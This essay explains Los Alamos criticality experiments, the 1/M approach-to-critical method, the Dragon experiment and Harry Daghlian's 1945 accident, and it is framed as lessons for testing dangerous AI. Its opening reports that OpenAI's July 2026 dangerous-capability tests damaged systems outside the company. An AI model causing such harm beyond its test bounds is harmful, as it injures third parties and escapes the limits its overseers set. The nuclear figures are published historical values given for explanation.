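# Criticality Experiments at Los Alamos, the Daghlian and Slotin Accidents, and What They Suggest for Testing Dangerous AI

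## What a critical mass is and how it is measured from below

A critical mass is the smallest amount of a fissile material, usually uranium-235 or plutonium-239, that sustains a nuclear chain reaction in a given shape and surroundings. Between 1944 and 1946, physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, measured critical masses by bringing pieces of material together by hand and counting neutrons as they went. Two of them, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died after accidents with the same plutonium core, nine months apart. The laboratory then moved the work to remote control and wrote down rules for it. AI developers now also test for danger by approaching it. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's tests of this kind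 damaged systems outside the company. How far the Los Alamos experience applies to AI testing depends a good deal on how the physicists could tell where the dangerous point lay before they reached it.

### The chain reaction and its three states

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into lighter ones. One split releases about 200 million electronvolts, roughly a million times the energy of a typical chemical reaction (Mumpower, 2026, *Nuclear fission*). The complete fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 yields as much energy as burning 2,700 tonnes of coal. Each split also releases two or three neutrons on average, and a neutron that hits another nucleus may split it. Many neutrons cause no further fission, because they are absorbed by a nucleus that doesn't split or they escape through the material's surface.

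The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of fissions that each fission causes in the next generation of the chain reaction. If k is 0.9, a generation of 1,000 fissions is followed by one of 900 and then one of 810. The reaction dies away, and the assembly is subcritical. If k is exactly 1, the reaction holds steady and the assembly is critical. If k is 1.1, the 1,000 fissions are followed by 1,100, then 1,210, and the number keeps growing, so the assembly is supercritical.

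A larger sphere loses a smaller share of its neutrons because they are produced throughout its volume but escape only through its surface, and volume grows faster than surface area. The critical mass also varies inversely with the square of the density, so metal squeezed to twice its normal density needs only a quarter as much mass to become critical.

The critical mass also depends on what surrounds the core. A reflector (the wartime word was tamper) is material around the core that sends escaping neutrons back in. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 235U and 239Pu Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021), a technical history of the Los Alamos measurements, gives 46.36 kilograms as today's critical mass for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235. With a thick reflector of natural uranium or tungsten carbide, the commonly reported figure is about 16 kilograms. A 20-kilogram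 sphere that is subcritical on its own can therefore go supercritical when someone stacks enough bricks of either material around it.

### Delayed neutrons and the band in which control is possible

In a solid lump of metal, a neutron takes about a hundred-millionth of a second to cause the next fission. If every neutron behaved like that, an assembly with k at 1.0006 would double its power every twelve millionths of a second, and no person or machine could hold an assembly at the critical point.

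More than 99 percent of the neutrons from fission are prompt, meaning that they come out at the moment of fission. The rest are delayed neutrons, which some of the fission fragments emit after radioactive decay. Keepin, Wimett and Zeigler (1957), in *Delayed Neutrons from Fissionable Isotopes of Uranium, Plutonium, and Thorium*, irradiated samples weighing a few grams, shot them through a pneumatic tube into a shielded counter in under half a second, and recorded the neutrons still coming out. The data fitted six groups of delayed neutrons, with half-lives from 0.18 to 54.5 seconds. For uranium-235 the average delay is 12.5 seconds, according to a US Department of Energy handbook chapter, *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*. Delayed neutrons make up only 0.65 percent of the total, but they raise the average time from one generation to the next to 0.08 seconds (0.65 percent of 12.5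 seconds), which is millions of times longer than prompt neutrons alone would give in metal.

This slow average holds only while the chain reaction depends on delayed neutrons. In a uranium-235 assembly with k at 1.003, prompt neutrons supply 99.35 percent of that, or 0.9965. Because this is below 1, the reaction would die out without the delayed neutrons, and power can grow only as fast as they appear. When k reaches about 1.0065, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves. The assembly is then prompt critical, and power grows too fast for anyone to respond.

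Physicists measure distance from the critical point as reactivity, defined as (k − 1)/k, which is zero at critical, negative below and positive above. A convenient unit is the dollar, the reactivity between critical and prompt critical, which equals the delayed fraction of the neutrons. A cent is a hundredth of a dollar. McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues (2000), in *A Review of Criticality Accidents*, compare calculated excursions, or sudden rises of power, for different sudden additions of reactivity. After an addition of one dollar, power rises and falls slowly enough that a mechanical device might still shut the reaction off. After an addition of $1.20, power spikes sharply, and their formula gives a spike width of about 27 millionths of a second for uranium metal.

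The size of a dollar depends on the material. The US Department of Energy's table *Delayed Neutron Fractions for Various Fuels* gives a delayed neutron fraction of 0.0065 for uranium-235 and 0.0020 for plutonium-239. Converting a dollar into a mass requires knowing how fast k rises as metal is added. *K-eff vs Fraction of Critical Mass* (Hutchinson, Cutler and colleagues, 2014) describes a rule of thumb used at Los Alamos, in which k for a metal assembly is roughly the ratio of its mass to the critical mass, raised to the power 0.30.

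| | Uranium-235 | Plutonium-239 |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed neutrons per fission | 0.0165 | 0.0063 |
| Delayed share of all fission neutrons (one dollar) | 0.0065 | 0.0020 |
| Extra mass that takes an assembly from critical to prompt critical | about 2.2% | about 0.7% |

For a bare uranium sphere that is critical at 46 kilograms, the controllable band is about one kilogram wide. The core in both fatal accidents was 6.2 kilograms of plutonium, and in a reflector that makes that mass just critical, the band is about 40 grams wide. Shape can narrow the band further. McLaughlin and colleagues report that in a wide, shallow tank of uranium solution at Oak Ridge in 1956, one millimetre of depth separated critical from prompt critical.

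### Why nobody could calculate the answer

When Los Alamos opened in April 1943, its theorists knew the equations but lacked the numbers to put into them. The number of neutrons per fission affects criticality more than any other quantity, and nobody had measured it for plutonium or for uranium-235 struck by fast neutrons. By the rule of thumb above, a 5 percent error in that number shifts the predicted critical mass by 15 to 19 percent. Most early measurements used samples of a few milligrams. Robert Serber, the theorist whose introductory lectures became *The Los Alamos Primer*, told the new staff that better data would help, but that in the end "the critical masses will have to be determined by actual test" (quoted by Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues).

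Calculations had been wrong before. Chicago Pile-1 (CP-1), the first nuclear reactor, went critical in December 1942 at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates had called for, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project. Its designers had deliberately left a margin, but they had also underestimated the multiplication factor, by only 0.003 or 0.004 according to Enrico Fermi, who led the work.

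Modern computer simulations still do not predict criticality exactly. When Hutchinson, Cutler and colleagues simulated a training assembly of thin uranium foils between plastic plates, it went critical at 20.2 foils. The real assembly needed about one and a half more, a difference they attribute to missing data on how neutrons scatter in that plastic.

### Counting neutrons below the critical point

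The test that Serber had in mind does not require anyone to reach the critical point. Put a steady neutron source inside a subcritical assembly. Each source neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after, and so on. Counting the original, the total is

M = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

where M is the neutron multiplication, the number of times the assembly amplifies its source. At k = 0.5 the assembly doubles the source. At 0.9 it multiplies it by 10, at 0.99 by 100. M runs off to infinity as k approaches 1, and a detector standing nearby registers the climb while the reaction is still unable to sustain itself.

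1/M is much easier to extrapolate than M, which rises toward infinity, because 1/M equals 1 − k and falls to zero at the critical point. In an approach to critical, or 1/M plot, the experimenter adds material in steps, plots 1/M after each one, and extends the line to estimate where it will reach zero.

Fermi's group worked out the critical size of CP-1, a stack of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium in them, as they built it layer by layer in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Every night they left an indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. Their only neutron source was the uranium itself, which emits a few neutrons spontaneously. This complicated the measurement, because a bigger pile contains more uranium and so a stronger source. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952),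 the declassified report on the pile, explains that Fermi corrected for this by dividing the square of the pile's effective radius by the foil's activity. That ratio would have stayed constant as the pile grew if an infinite lattice of the same material had a k of exactly 1, but in CP-1 it fell steadily towards zero.

His published readings show how the forecast moved. The last column here comes from drawing a straight line through each pair of readings.

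| Layers | Radius squared over activity | Layer at which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 29 and 33 | 229 and 178 | 47 |
| 36 and 41 | 149 and 98 | 51 |
| 47 and 51 | 52 and 25 | 55 |
| 51 and 54 | 25 and 9.5 | 56 |

The early forecasts were nine layers too low, which was the safe direction to err. Fermi did not rely on them alone. Well before the critical layer, his group slid strips of cadmium, a strong neutron absorber, into the pile. Any single strip could keep it subcritical, and once a day they took the strips out, with precautions, to check their progress. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor projects, recounts that the 57th and last layer went on during the night of 1 December. The pile went critical the following afternoon. With all the cadmium out, k was 1.0006, about nine cents above critical, and the power doubled every minute. Fermi found it "rather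 easy" to hold the power steady by occasionally moving a rod a centimetre or two.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a detector registers 100 counts a minute from a source alone. It registers 200 with 20 kilograms of metal around the source, 400 with 30 kilograms, and 1,000 with 36 kilograms. Dividing each count by 100 gives the multiplication, M.

| Metal (kg) | Counts | M | 1/M | Predicted critical mass if M is off by 10% either way (kg) |
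|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 20 | 200 | 2 | 0.50 | 36.7 to 45.0 |
| 30 | 400 | 4 | 0.25 | 38.8 to 41.5 |
| 36 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.10 | 39.6 to 40.5 |

The values of 1/M lie on a straight line that falls from 1 at zero mass to zero at 40 kilograms. At 20 kilograms the true M is 2. If a 10 percent error makes it 1.8, a line drawn from 1 at zero mass through the measured point predicts a critical mass of 45 kilograms. If the error makes it 2.2, the prediction is 36.7 kilograms. At 36 kilograms, a 10 percent error in M changes the prediction by half a kilogram or less. In general, the percentage error in the predicted mass is about the percentage error in M divided by (M − 1), so it shrinks as M grows.

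The measurement becomes more precise as the experiment becomes more dangerous. An experimenter who stops at 20 kilograms is safe but does not know the critical mass to within eight kilograms. Knowing it to within one kilogram requires stacking 36. In this example each kilogram adds 0.025 to k, so for uranium-235 the controllable band, which is one dollar wide, spans about 0.26 kilograms. That is less than a third of the uncertainty that remains at 36 kilograms. The uncertainty falls below the width of the band only when M passes about 32, with little more than a kilogram left to add before criticality.

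At 20 kilograms, the assembly is 20 kilograms short of critical, and the forecasts of that shortfall range from 16.7 to 25. At 36 kilograms, it is 4 kilograms short, and the forecasts range from 3.6 to 4.5. The experimenter always knows the remaining mass to within about a quarter, so a person who never adds more than half of the remaining mass predicted by the plot will not overshoot, provided 10 percent is an accurate estimate of the error.

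The wartime record shows why that proviso matters. Uranium reached Los Alamos slowly, and the bare spheres its physicists measured grew from about half a kilogram in October 1944 to 14 or 15 kilograms the following April, less than a third of the bare critical mass. Their reports gave no estimate of that mass, but Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues calculated one in 2021 from the original readings. The estimates varied widely for small spheres and improved for larger ones, as the arithmetic predicts. The best was 50.8 ± 2.5 kilograms, compared with the modern value of 46.36 kilograms.

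The estimate of 50.8 kilograms is respectable for an extrapolation from so far below critical, but it is too high by nearly twice its stated error, and an overestimate is dangerous. If an experimenter had trusted it and built a bare sphere of that mass, the sphere would have been about four dollars of reactivity above critical, by the Los Alamos rule of thumb. The stated error is probably too small, since the wartime uncertainties covered only counting statistics, and the surviving documents disagree about the enrichment of the metal, where a difference of one percentage point changes the critical mass by about a kilogram.

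The method is far more accurate near critical. In five runs with the foil assembly in 2012 and 2013, Hutchinson, Cutler and colleagues used the last two points of the plot to predict what k would be after the final foil. The predictions were within 0.003 of the measured values, and every run ended between 1 and 40 cents above critical, inside the controllable band.

### When the line bends

*Fundamental-mode sources in approach-to-critical experiments*, a Los Alamos conference paper, notes that the plot is usually a curve, and that the direction of the bend determines whether it is safe. If the curve starts steep and flattens out, a straight line through the early points hits the axis too soon, and the experimenter stops short of the critical mass. Metal tends to behave this way because k rises quickly with the first kilograms and slowly with the last. The first multiplication ever measured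 in plutonium was 1.197, in a sphere of around 100 grams. A straight line through that single point would put the critical mass near 0.6 kilograms, a tenth of the mass of the core that Daghlian and Slotin later handled. A plot can also bend the other way, in which case a straight line overestimates the critical mass and is unsafe to rely on. The paper attributes part of the problem to the position of the source neutrons. A neutron released near the centre sets off more fissions than one released near the edge, so units of equal size can add unequal amounts to M.

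Detector counts can also mislead, because they stand in for M only if the source, the detector and the path between them stay the same from one step to the next. Suppose that at 36 kilograms in the invented example, a newly placed block hides the detector from a third of the neutrons. The count drops from 1,000 to 667, M appears to be 6.7, and the predicted critical mass rises from 40 kilograms to 42.4. Reading the counter too early causes a similar error. Just below critical, the chains started by each source neutron run through many generations, and Fermi observed that the intensity then takes a long time to level off. Someone who reads the counter before it does gets too low a value of M and overestimates how much more material it would take to reach criticality.

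A plot also applies only to the kind of change the experimenter has been making. If the experimenter has been adding uranium by the kilogram to a fixed arrangement, the line predicts the effect of the next kilogram. It does not predict the effect of adding a brick of reflector or moving two halves of a core closer together, each of which needs its own plot.

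## Los Alamos experiments by hand before the first death, 1944-45

Two groups at Los Alamos used this method on the first uranium and plutonium to reach the laboratory. The Research Division, led by the physicist Robert Wilson, measured neutron multiplication in metal spheres. The Critical Assemblies Group, led by Otto Frisch, stacked small cubes of a uranium compound until they were critical or close to it. Frisch had reason to distrust calculated critical masses. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) recounts that in March 1940 he and Rudolf Peierls predicted a critical mass of 0.6 kilograms for uranium-235. The true figure for a bare sphere is almost 80 times larger.

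### Metal spheres and hydride cubes

The metal came as half-shells that fitted inside one another, so Wilson's division could enlarge a sphere whenever more arrived. Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues list outer diameters of 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 inches, from slightly smaller than a golf ball to about the size of a grapefruit. The physicists measured how much each sphere multiplied neutrons from a polonium source or the Water Boiler, the laboratory's small reactor. They repeated the measurement on the two largest spheres inside about 900 kilograms of natural uranium, and again inside a stack of tungsten carbide blocks. From these readings they estimated critical masses of 15.8 kilograms in natural uranium and 13.8 in tungsten carbide, compared with the usual figure of about 16.

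The metal was so precious that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, wanted it under guard at all times. Wilson recalls in *A Reluctant Division Leader* that one experiment had to stop each night so the guard could sleep, until the army issued Wilson a revolver and let him guard the metal himself.

Frisch's group worked with uranium hydride because there was not yet enough uranium for a critical assembly of pure metal. Hydrogen slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons cause fission more readily, so the hydride goes critical with less uranium. *Weapon Physics Division*, a chapter of the laboratory's official history, gives two more reasons. The group could gain experience with faster and faster reactions by removing hydrogen in stages, and nobody had yet ruled out a bomb made of hydride.

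The chemists pressed the hydride with a plastic binder into cubes half an inch or an inch across, with about ten hydrogen atoms for each uranium atom. In November 1944 the group had so few cubes that it stacked seven cubes of plain polythene for every one of hydride, which raised the ratio of hydrogen to uranium to 80. Production rose from a quarter of a kilogram a day in September to between half a kilogram and a kilogram in December. The group lowered the ratio to 40, 25 and 15, and finally reached criticality with undiluted cubes.

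It then predicted the critical mass in different reflectors from 1/M plots. Hutchinson and colleagues simulated the same arrangements in 2021:

| Reflector | Wartime prediction (kg) | Modern simulation (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Beryllium oxide | 5.91 ± 0.09 | 6.5 |
| Natural uranium | 11.9 ± 0.2 | 10.6 |
| Tungsten carbide | 12.62 ± 0.2 | 12.8 |
| Iron | 14.2 ± 0.3 | 14.6 |
| Lead | 15.8 ± 0.3 | – |
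| None | 24.2 to 31.8 | 33.8 |

Most of the predictions were slightly low, which is the safe direction. The one for natural uranium was 12 percent too high, several times its stated margin of error, but sparse wartime records make the simulation uncertain too. The group never had enough hydride to go critical with a lead reflector or with no reflector.

Frisch's group built machines for some of this work. In one, the hydride sat in a steel tray that slid in from the side, and part of the beryllium oxide reflector rested on a movable platform. In another, compressed air lifted the lower half of the reflector, with hydride in it, into the upper half. Both machines had an automatic scram, a rapid shutdown that separates parts of the assembly, which was triggered if a detector outside registered more neutrons than a set limit. Hutchinson and colleagues note that both machines closely resemble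 those in use today. But the group also stacked some of the beryllium oxide assemblies by hand, with no safety features. People were in the room for all of these critical-mass measurements, including those with a scram.

### The Dragon

In October 1944 Frisch proposed an experiment to produce a chain reaction that ran on prompt neutrons alone, as a bomb's must. Every reactor built so far had relied on delayed neutrons, and nobody had yet observed a chain reaction without them. Frisch suggested leaving a hole in a nearly critical assembly and dropping the missing piece through it, which would make the assembly prompt critical for about a hundredth of a second. In a 1969 talk quoted by Kimpland, Grove and colleagues (2021) in *Critical Assemblies*, he recalled hearing that Fermi had nodded with pleasure at the idea and Richard Feynman had chuckled that it was "just like tickling the tail of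 a sleeping dragon". The experiment became known as the Dragon.

Frisch's report of September 1945, reprinted in Malenfant's *Experiments with the Dragon Machine* (2005), describes a steel derrick about 12 feet high with four vertical guides running down it. The guides passed through a hole in a steel table, where the group built the main mass of hydride around them. The falling piece, or slug, was a steel box of hydride 14 inches long. Part of the main assembly sat in a separate safety box, which compressed air could raise into place or lower. With the safety box down, the assembly could not react even if the slug was at its centre.

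To start a drop, the operator had to lower the safety box before current would flow to the electromagnet that hoisted the slug. At the top, a latch slid under the slug to catch it if the power failed. The operator then raised the safety box, checked the settings, made sure nobody was near the assembly, and pressed a button labelled HWG, for "Here We Go". Pressing it allowed the latch to come out without cutting off the magnet. When the operator released the button, the slug fell. If anyone tried these steps in the wrong order, the magnet released the slug early and it fell harmlessly, either onto the latch or through an assembly whose safety box was still down.

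As the slug entered the hydride, k climbed past prompt critical. In one well-recorded drop, number 73, the slug moved at about 7 metres a second and stayed in the prompt-critical region for 7.8 centimetres, or 11 thousandths of a second. The number of neutrons grew throughout that time, so the fission rate peaked just as the slug was leaving the region. Then k fell below prompt critical and the burst died away. Most of the fissions came within about 3 thousandths of a second. The reaction stopped because gravity carried the slug out, and McLaughlin and colleagues point out that heat from the fissions generally played no part in stopping it.

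Frisch worked out how large a burst should be. If S is the number of fissions the neutron source causes each second, the total number of fissions in the burst is

N = 2πST·e^A

T depends on how fast k changes as the slug crosses the prompt-critical point, and was about one second in drop 73. A measures the total growth during the crossing. It is the amount by which k on prompt neutrons alone exceeds 1, divided by the time between one fission and the next (about 1.5 millionths of a second in this assembly), and added up over the whole crossing. Drop 73 produced 2 × 10¹¹ fissions from a source causing about 100,000 a second, which makes A about 12.6.

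Because A is an exponent, a small change in k greatly changes the size of the burst. Based on the figures for drop 73, an increase of 0.0001 in k would have roughly doubled the burst, and an increase of 0.001 would have made it about a thousand times larger. The group had found that k changed by about 0.001 when the slug shifted sideways in its guides, which had an eighth of an inch of slack. They tilted the tower by 1.5 degrees so that the slug always slid down the same side, which reduced the uncertainty in k to about 0.0001.

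The experimenters also could not measure k directly under the conditions that mattered, because holding the slug still in a prompt-critical position would have blown up the assembly. Instead, they measured k with the assembly less reactive and extrapolated, assuming that the effects of moving the slug and moving the controls added together. They could check that assumption only roughly, and only where it was safe to hold the slug still. To allow for error, they began with settings at which no burst could occur and raised k in small steps over repeated drops of the slug.

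The first bursts came on 18 or 20 January 1945 (accounts differ). Over the next few weeks the group made them larger, partly by dropping the slug again after two or three minutes, while delayed neutrons from the first drop were still strengthening the source. The largest burst in the second version of the assembly peaked at 20,000 kilowatts and warmed 15.4 kilograms of hydride by 6°C.

On 1 February the group had to return about two thirds of its hydride to the chemists, who were turning it into metal for bombs. It mixed the remaining 5.4 kilograms with polythene, used the bursts to study delayed neutrons and gamma rays, and again made them steadily stronger. On 11 February a burst of about 6 × 10¹⁵ fissions heated the cubes so much that they blistered and swelled. Based on the heat capacity in Frisch's report, that many fissions would have warmed the hydride by about 60°C on average. The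 assembly expanded by about an eighth of an inch, which lowered k so far that it could produce no more bursts. Nobody was hurt and no radioactive material escaped.

*Weapon Physics Division* reports that before the first drop, the group tested whether strong neutron irradiation would make the plastic expand, because swollen cubes could trap the slug in the middle of the assembly. Heat from the last burst expanded the plastic by about as much as the slack in the guides, but the slug still got through. If it had stuck, Frisch expected an explosion equal to a few ounces of high explosive. The group usually worked beside its assemblies, but the operators would probably have been safe because the Dragon's control room was about 40 feet away, behind five feet of concrete and earth.

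### The water tank

Frisch's group also tested the safety of other people's work by placing various amounts and shapes of enriched uranium in water to find out when flooding would be dangerous. Water reflects and slows neutrons, so a piece of uranium that is safe when dry may go critical when wet, and a bomb might end up in water if an aircraft crew had to jettison it.

On 6 June 1945, Los Alamos experimenters tested 35.4 kilograms of uranium metal averaging 79.2 percent uranium-235. They stacked small cubes and blocks of the metal into a rough sphere inside a six-inch polythene box and filled the gaps around it with more polythene. They then placed the box in a large tank and slowly let in water. They expected the assembly to approach criticality as the water rose around the box, but it went critical before the water had covered the box.

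The box was not watertight, so water had probably seeped in among the cubes and slowed neutrons inside the uranium, as well as reflecting them from outside. McLaughlin and colleagues cite a rough calculation that filling half-millimetre gaps in the metal with water raises k by about 0.02, and filling one-millimetre gaps raises it by about 0.04. For uranium-235, these increases are about three and six dollars of reactivity.

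The assembly had no emergency shutdown, and the valve that let water in was 15 feet from the valve that let it out. It took 5 or 10 seconds to bring the reaction under control, as the water in the box boiled and the level in the tank fell. By then there had been 3 or 4 × 10¹⁶ fissions, enough to heat the metal by more than 200°C on average. Three people received doses of 66, 66 and 7.4 rep, a unit roughly equal to the later rad; a dose of a few hundred is often fatal. *Weapon Physics Division* records no ill effects except that one man lost a little hair. The uranium was too radioactive to handle at first, and the group postponed other experiments but was using the metal again three days later.

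A scram that emptied the tank quickly, through a valve or a drop mechanism, would have prevented most of the fissions that came after the first spike of power. McLaughlin and colleagues put that spike at around 3 × 10¹⁵ fissions, less than a tenth of the total. It was too fast for any machine to prevent, but nearly all of the remaining fissions came during the seconds that followed.

According to Hutchinson and colleagues, neither the Dragon's last burst nor the water-tank excursion in June counted as a criticality accident at the time. The term did not yet exist, and the laboratory documented Daghlian's accident that August as its first. Excluding the Dragon's burst is still defensible, since the group meant to go beyond prompt critical and was increasing the bursts on purpose. The water-tank excursion is harder to exclude, because nobody intended the tank to go critical when it did. *Weapon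 Physics Division*, written after the war, calls the excursion "the first accident with critical materials".

### Robert Wilson's near miss

Wilson had objected to the way Frisch's critical assemblies group worked. Physicists who ran cyclotrons, the particle accelerators Wilson knew best, protected themselves with elaborate safety devices. The group decided to do without such devices and, in Wilson's words, "to depend on their wits alone". He thought they had good reasons, including that each assembly might be quite different from the last. He still argued forcefully, but then let the matter drop because the group was not in his division.

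A few months later, one of its physicists came to use the cyclotron, and it was Wilson's turn to help. The visitor had brought a small wooden table, one neutron counter and boxes of hydride cubes. When he had stacked quite a large pile of cubes, Wilson asked why the counter wasn't registering anything. The physicist told him this was normal and that it would start when they got closer to critical. Wilson was uneasy, so he checked the counter and found its high voltage was off. When they switched it on, the counter began counting rapidly. By Wilson's account, a few more cubes would have taken the stack past critical and could have killed them.

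The physicist had made two mistakes. He stacked the cubes on a wooden table instead of his usual metal one, and he relied on a dead neutron counter. The hydrogen in the wood slowed neutrons and sent them back into the stack, so fewer cubes were needed to go critical. His experience of how many cubes were safe no longer applied, and the dead counter could not show the rise in neutrons. A proper 1/M plot would have exposed the fault before he placed the first cube, because the plot requires a starting count and a dead counter gives none.

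Wilson reprimanded the physicist, then complained to the group leader, the division leader and finally Oppenheimer. But he returned the next day, as scheduled, to Trinity, the desert site where the laboratory was preparing its first bomb test. He later believed that he might have saved two lives if he had stayed to press the matter. "To this day, the incident is on my conscience," he wrote. He may have been too hard on himself. He had already complained to Oppenheimer, and it is far from certain that he, as a division leader from another part of the laboratory, could have changed how the group worked.

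### Haste and the machines that already existed

Hutchinson and colleagues warn against dismissing this work as sloppy. Thousands of soldiers were dying every day in 1945, and nobody could calculate accurately whether an irregular pile of several materials would go critical. The experiments also mattered to the bomb, and Oppenheimer asked to hear at once if they showed any serious change in the estimated critical mass.

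The shortage of material made the haste worse. Oppenheimer and his technical board ranked the experiments, often at night in his office, and cancelled some because other work needed the same uranium. Wilson's division gave up a planned 5-inch sphere, partly because of the schedule. Frisch recalled running the Dragon in three periods of a few days each, while the chemists waited for the hydride. *Foreword* (2021), the introduction to a set of technical histories of the project, notes that nobody measured a bare critical mass directly during the war, for lack of time or material.

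All this explains why the physicists ran the experiments in 1945 instead of waiting for better calculations or more metal. It explains much less about why they ran some of them without protection. Frisch's group already had lift machines that shut themselves down. It built the Dragon, with its interlocks and thick wall, in a few weeks, and Frisch described the result as primitive, held together in places with ordinary clamps. The differences between assemblies may partly explain the lack of protection, since a machine designed for one shape may not suit the next. But one of the lift machines worked with three different reflectors, and a wall protects people from any assembly behind it.

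Some precautions would have taken only a few minutes. The experimenters in June could have filled the polythene box with water beforehand to see whether it leaked, or put one person at each valve. Wilson's visitor needed only to check that his counter was on. Skipping such steps did not end the war any sooner, and an accident could delay the work by far more than the time saved, as the group found in June when it had to postpone its other experiments.

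The group seems to have matched its precautions to how dangerous an experiment was meant to be. The Dragon was supposed to go prompt critical, so its designers asked what would happen if the slug stuck, the power failed or the operator did things in the wrong order. A stack of cubes or a tank of water was supposed to stay below critical or barely reach it, and the people beside it relied on stopping in time. That left them exposed to anything that made k rise faster than they expected, such as a leak or a wooden table. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction* (Baker, Bistline and colleagues, 1945), the original Dragon report, lists 17 people who did the work, including Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin.

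## Harry Daghlian, 21 August 1945

By August 1945 Frisch's group had plutonium to work with as well as uranium. On the evening of 21 August, Harry Daghlian, a 24-year-old physicist, was testing a plutonium core that weighed 6.2 kilograms and was about 9 centimetres across. It came in two halves with a nickel coating about an eighth of a millimetre thick. The laboratory had made it for a third bomb, but Japan had announced its surrender on 15 August.

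The core was too small to sustain a chain reaction by itself. Daghlian wanted to find out how much tungsten carbide reflector would make it critical, much as Wilson's division had done with its uranium spheres that spring. He had less room for error than they did, because the controllable band is narrower for plutonium.

### The last brick

*What Has Happened to the Survivors of the Early Los Alamos Nuclear Accidents?* (Hempelmann, Lushbaugh and Voelz, 1979) gives the fullest account of the evening. Experimenters had already completed two similar runs with the bricks that day. A third, with five bricks on each side, was scheduled for the next morning, but Daghlian started it at 9:55 that night. No other experimenter was there. Robert Hemmerly, a security guard, sat at a desk 10 to 12 feet away with his back to the core, reading a newspaper.

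Each brick weighed 4.4 kilograms. If they were the same blocks that Wilson's division had used, each had about a fifth of the volume of an ordinary house brick. Daghlian stacked them around the core by hand until he had completed four layers and needed only one more brick to finish the fifth. That brick would have brought the reflector to 236 kilograms, or about 54 bricks. As he moved it over the stack, the readings on the neutron counters beside him began to climb rapidly. He realised that adding the brick would make the assembly supercritical and started to pull it back, but it slipped from his hand and landed on the middle of the stack.

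A blue glow surrounded the assembly, and Hemmerly saw a bright flash on his newspaper. Daghlian pushed the brick off with his right hand and then began to take the stack apart. When he reached the hospital half an hour after the accident, his hands were swollen, numb and tingling.

The counters worked, registering the rise in neutrons before the brick was in place. Unlike Wilson's visitor, Daghlian had a clear warning and acted on it.

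A counter can show the effect of a brick only once the brick is close enough to send neutrons back, so Daghlian had to hold the brick above the core to learn that adding it was unsafe. He then had to move it away without dropping it, because it would fall onto the assembly, with the same effect as if he had ignored the counters and put it there. In one of Frisch's lift machines, by contrast, the moving half sat underneath, so if it fell, it fell away from the rest of the assembly.

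All of this comes from Daghlian's own account. Malenfant (1996) notes in *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* that the guard did not see the brick fall, so there was no independent observer. Daghlian had also dismantled the assembly, so nobody could reconstruct exactly how the bricks had been arranged. His account is believable, but nobody else could confirm what the counters showed or how he was holding the brick.

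### How far past critical

About 10¹⁶ plutonium atoms split during the accident, releasing some 320 kilojoules, roughly enough to bring a litre of water to the boil. The nickel coating did not break, so no plutonium escaped.

McLaughlin and colleagues calculated how quickly fissions would build up in this core at different levels of reactivity. They concluded that if the excess reactivity was no more than 15 cents, the brick must have stayed on the stack for several seconds, which they consider reasonable. They do not say whether the 15 cents is measured from critical or from prompt critical, but only prompt critical fits the number of fissions. At 15 cents above critical, the power of a plutonium assembly takes about 45 seconds to double, so a few seconds would have produced a tiny fraction of 10¹⁶ fissions. Fifteen cents above prompt critical is $1.15 above critical, where power rises almost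 instantly until heat from the fissions limits it.

The assembly was subcritical before the brick fell and prompt critical afterward, so the brick must have added more than a dollar of reactivity where it landed. If Daghlian had used smaller or lighter pieces of reflector for the last few steps, each worth less than a dollar, dropping one on the subcritical assembly could not have made it prompt critical.

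A fast scram would also have helped, as it would have with the water tank in June. By a rough calculation, an assembly 10 cents above prompt critical would have produced only about a fifth of its fissions in the first spike and the rest while the brick lay on the stack. A machine that separated the parts within a tenth of a second could have prevented most of the fissions and might have saved Daghlian's life.

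On 2 October, Louis Slotin, Otto Frisch and Paul Aebersold repeated the experiment to work out how much radiation Daghlian had received. McLaughlin and colleagues state explicitly that the repeat reached about 60 cents above critical. It never became prompt critical, but it still produced about 6 × 10¹⁵ fissions, more than half as many as the accident. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Radiation Doses in the Pajarito Accident of May 21, 1946* (1948), which covers both fatal accidents, records that the radiation built up over "several seconds" and that nobody saw a blue glow, even in a darkened room.

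The rerun showed that an assembly can be dangerous to stand beside even when it stays below prompt critical. At 60 cents, power in plutonium doubles every two or three seconds, which gives a machine ample time to shut the reaction down. But a person standing where Daghlian stood would have received more than half of his neutron dose during the rerun.

### The doses

Neither man was wearing a film badge, so the physicists and doctors had to work out the doses afterwards. They could estimate how many neutrons had struck each man by measuring the sodium-24 in a blood sample and comparing the result with tests on models of the human body. Sodium-24 is a radioactive isotope with a half-life of about 15 hours, and it forms when neutrons strike the body's ordinary sodium.

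Gamma rays left no such trace. Most of Daghlian's gamma dose came from the fission products in the core while he took the stack apart, so the estimate depended on how long he had stood there. He thought he had stayed near the assembly for at least ten minutes, but the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory report assumed an exposure of about 100 seconds.

The published figures are in rads and rems. A rad measures the energy that radiation deposits in each gram of tissue. A rem adjusts that figure for how much harm the radiation does, since a rad of neutrons does more damage than a rad of gamma rays.

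| | Neutrons, Hempelmann and colleagues (rad) | Gamma rays, Hempelmann and colleagues (rad) | Total, McLaughlin and colleagues (rem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daghlian | 200 | 110 | 510 |
| Hemmerly | 8 | 0.1 | about 50 |

Daghlian's figures agree if each rad of neutrons counts double, since 2 × 200 + 110 = 510. The same calculation gives Hemmerly about 16 rem, a third of the figure in the last column, so at least one of the estimates for him is quite inaccurate.

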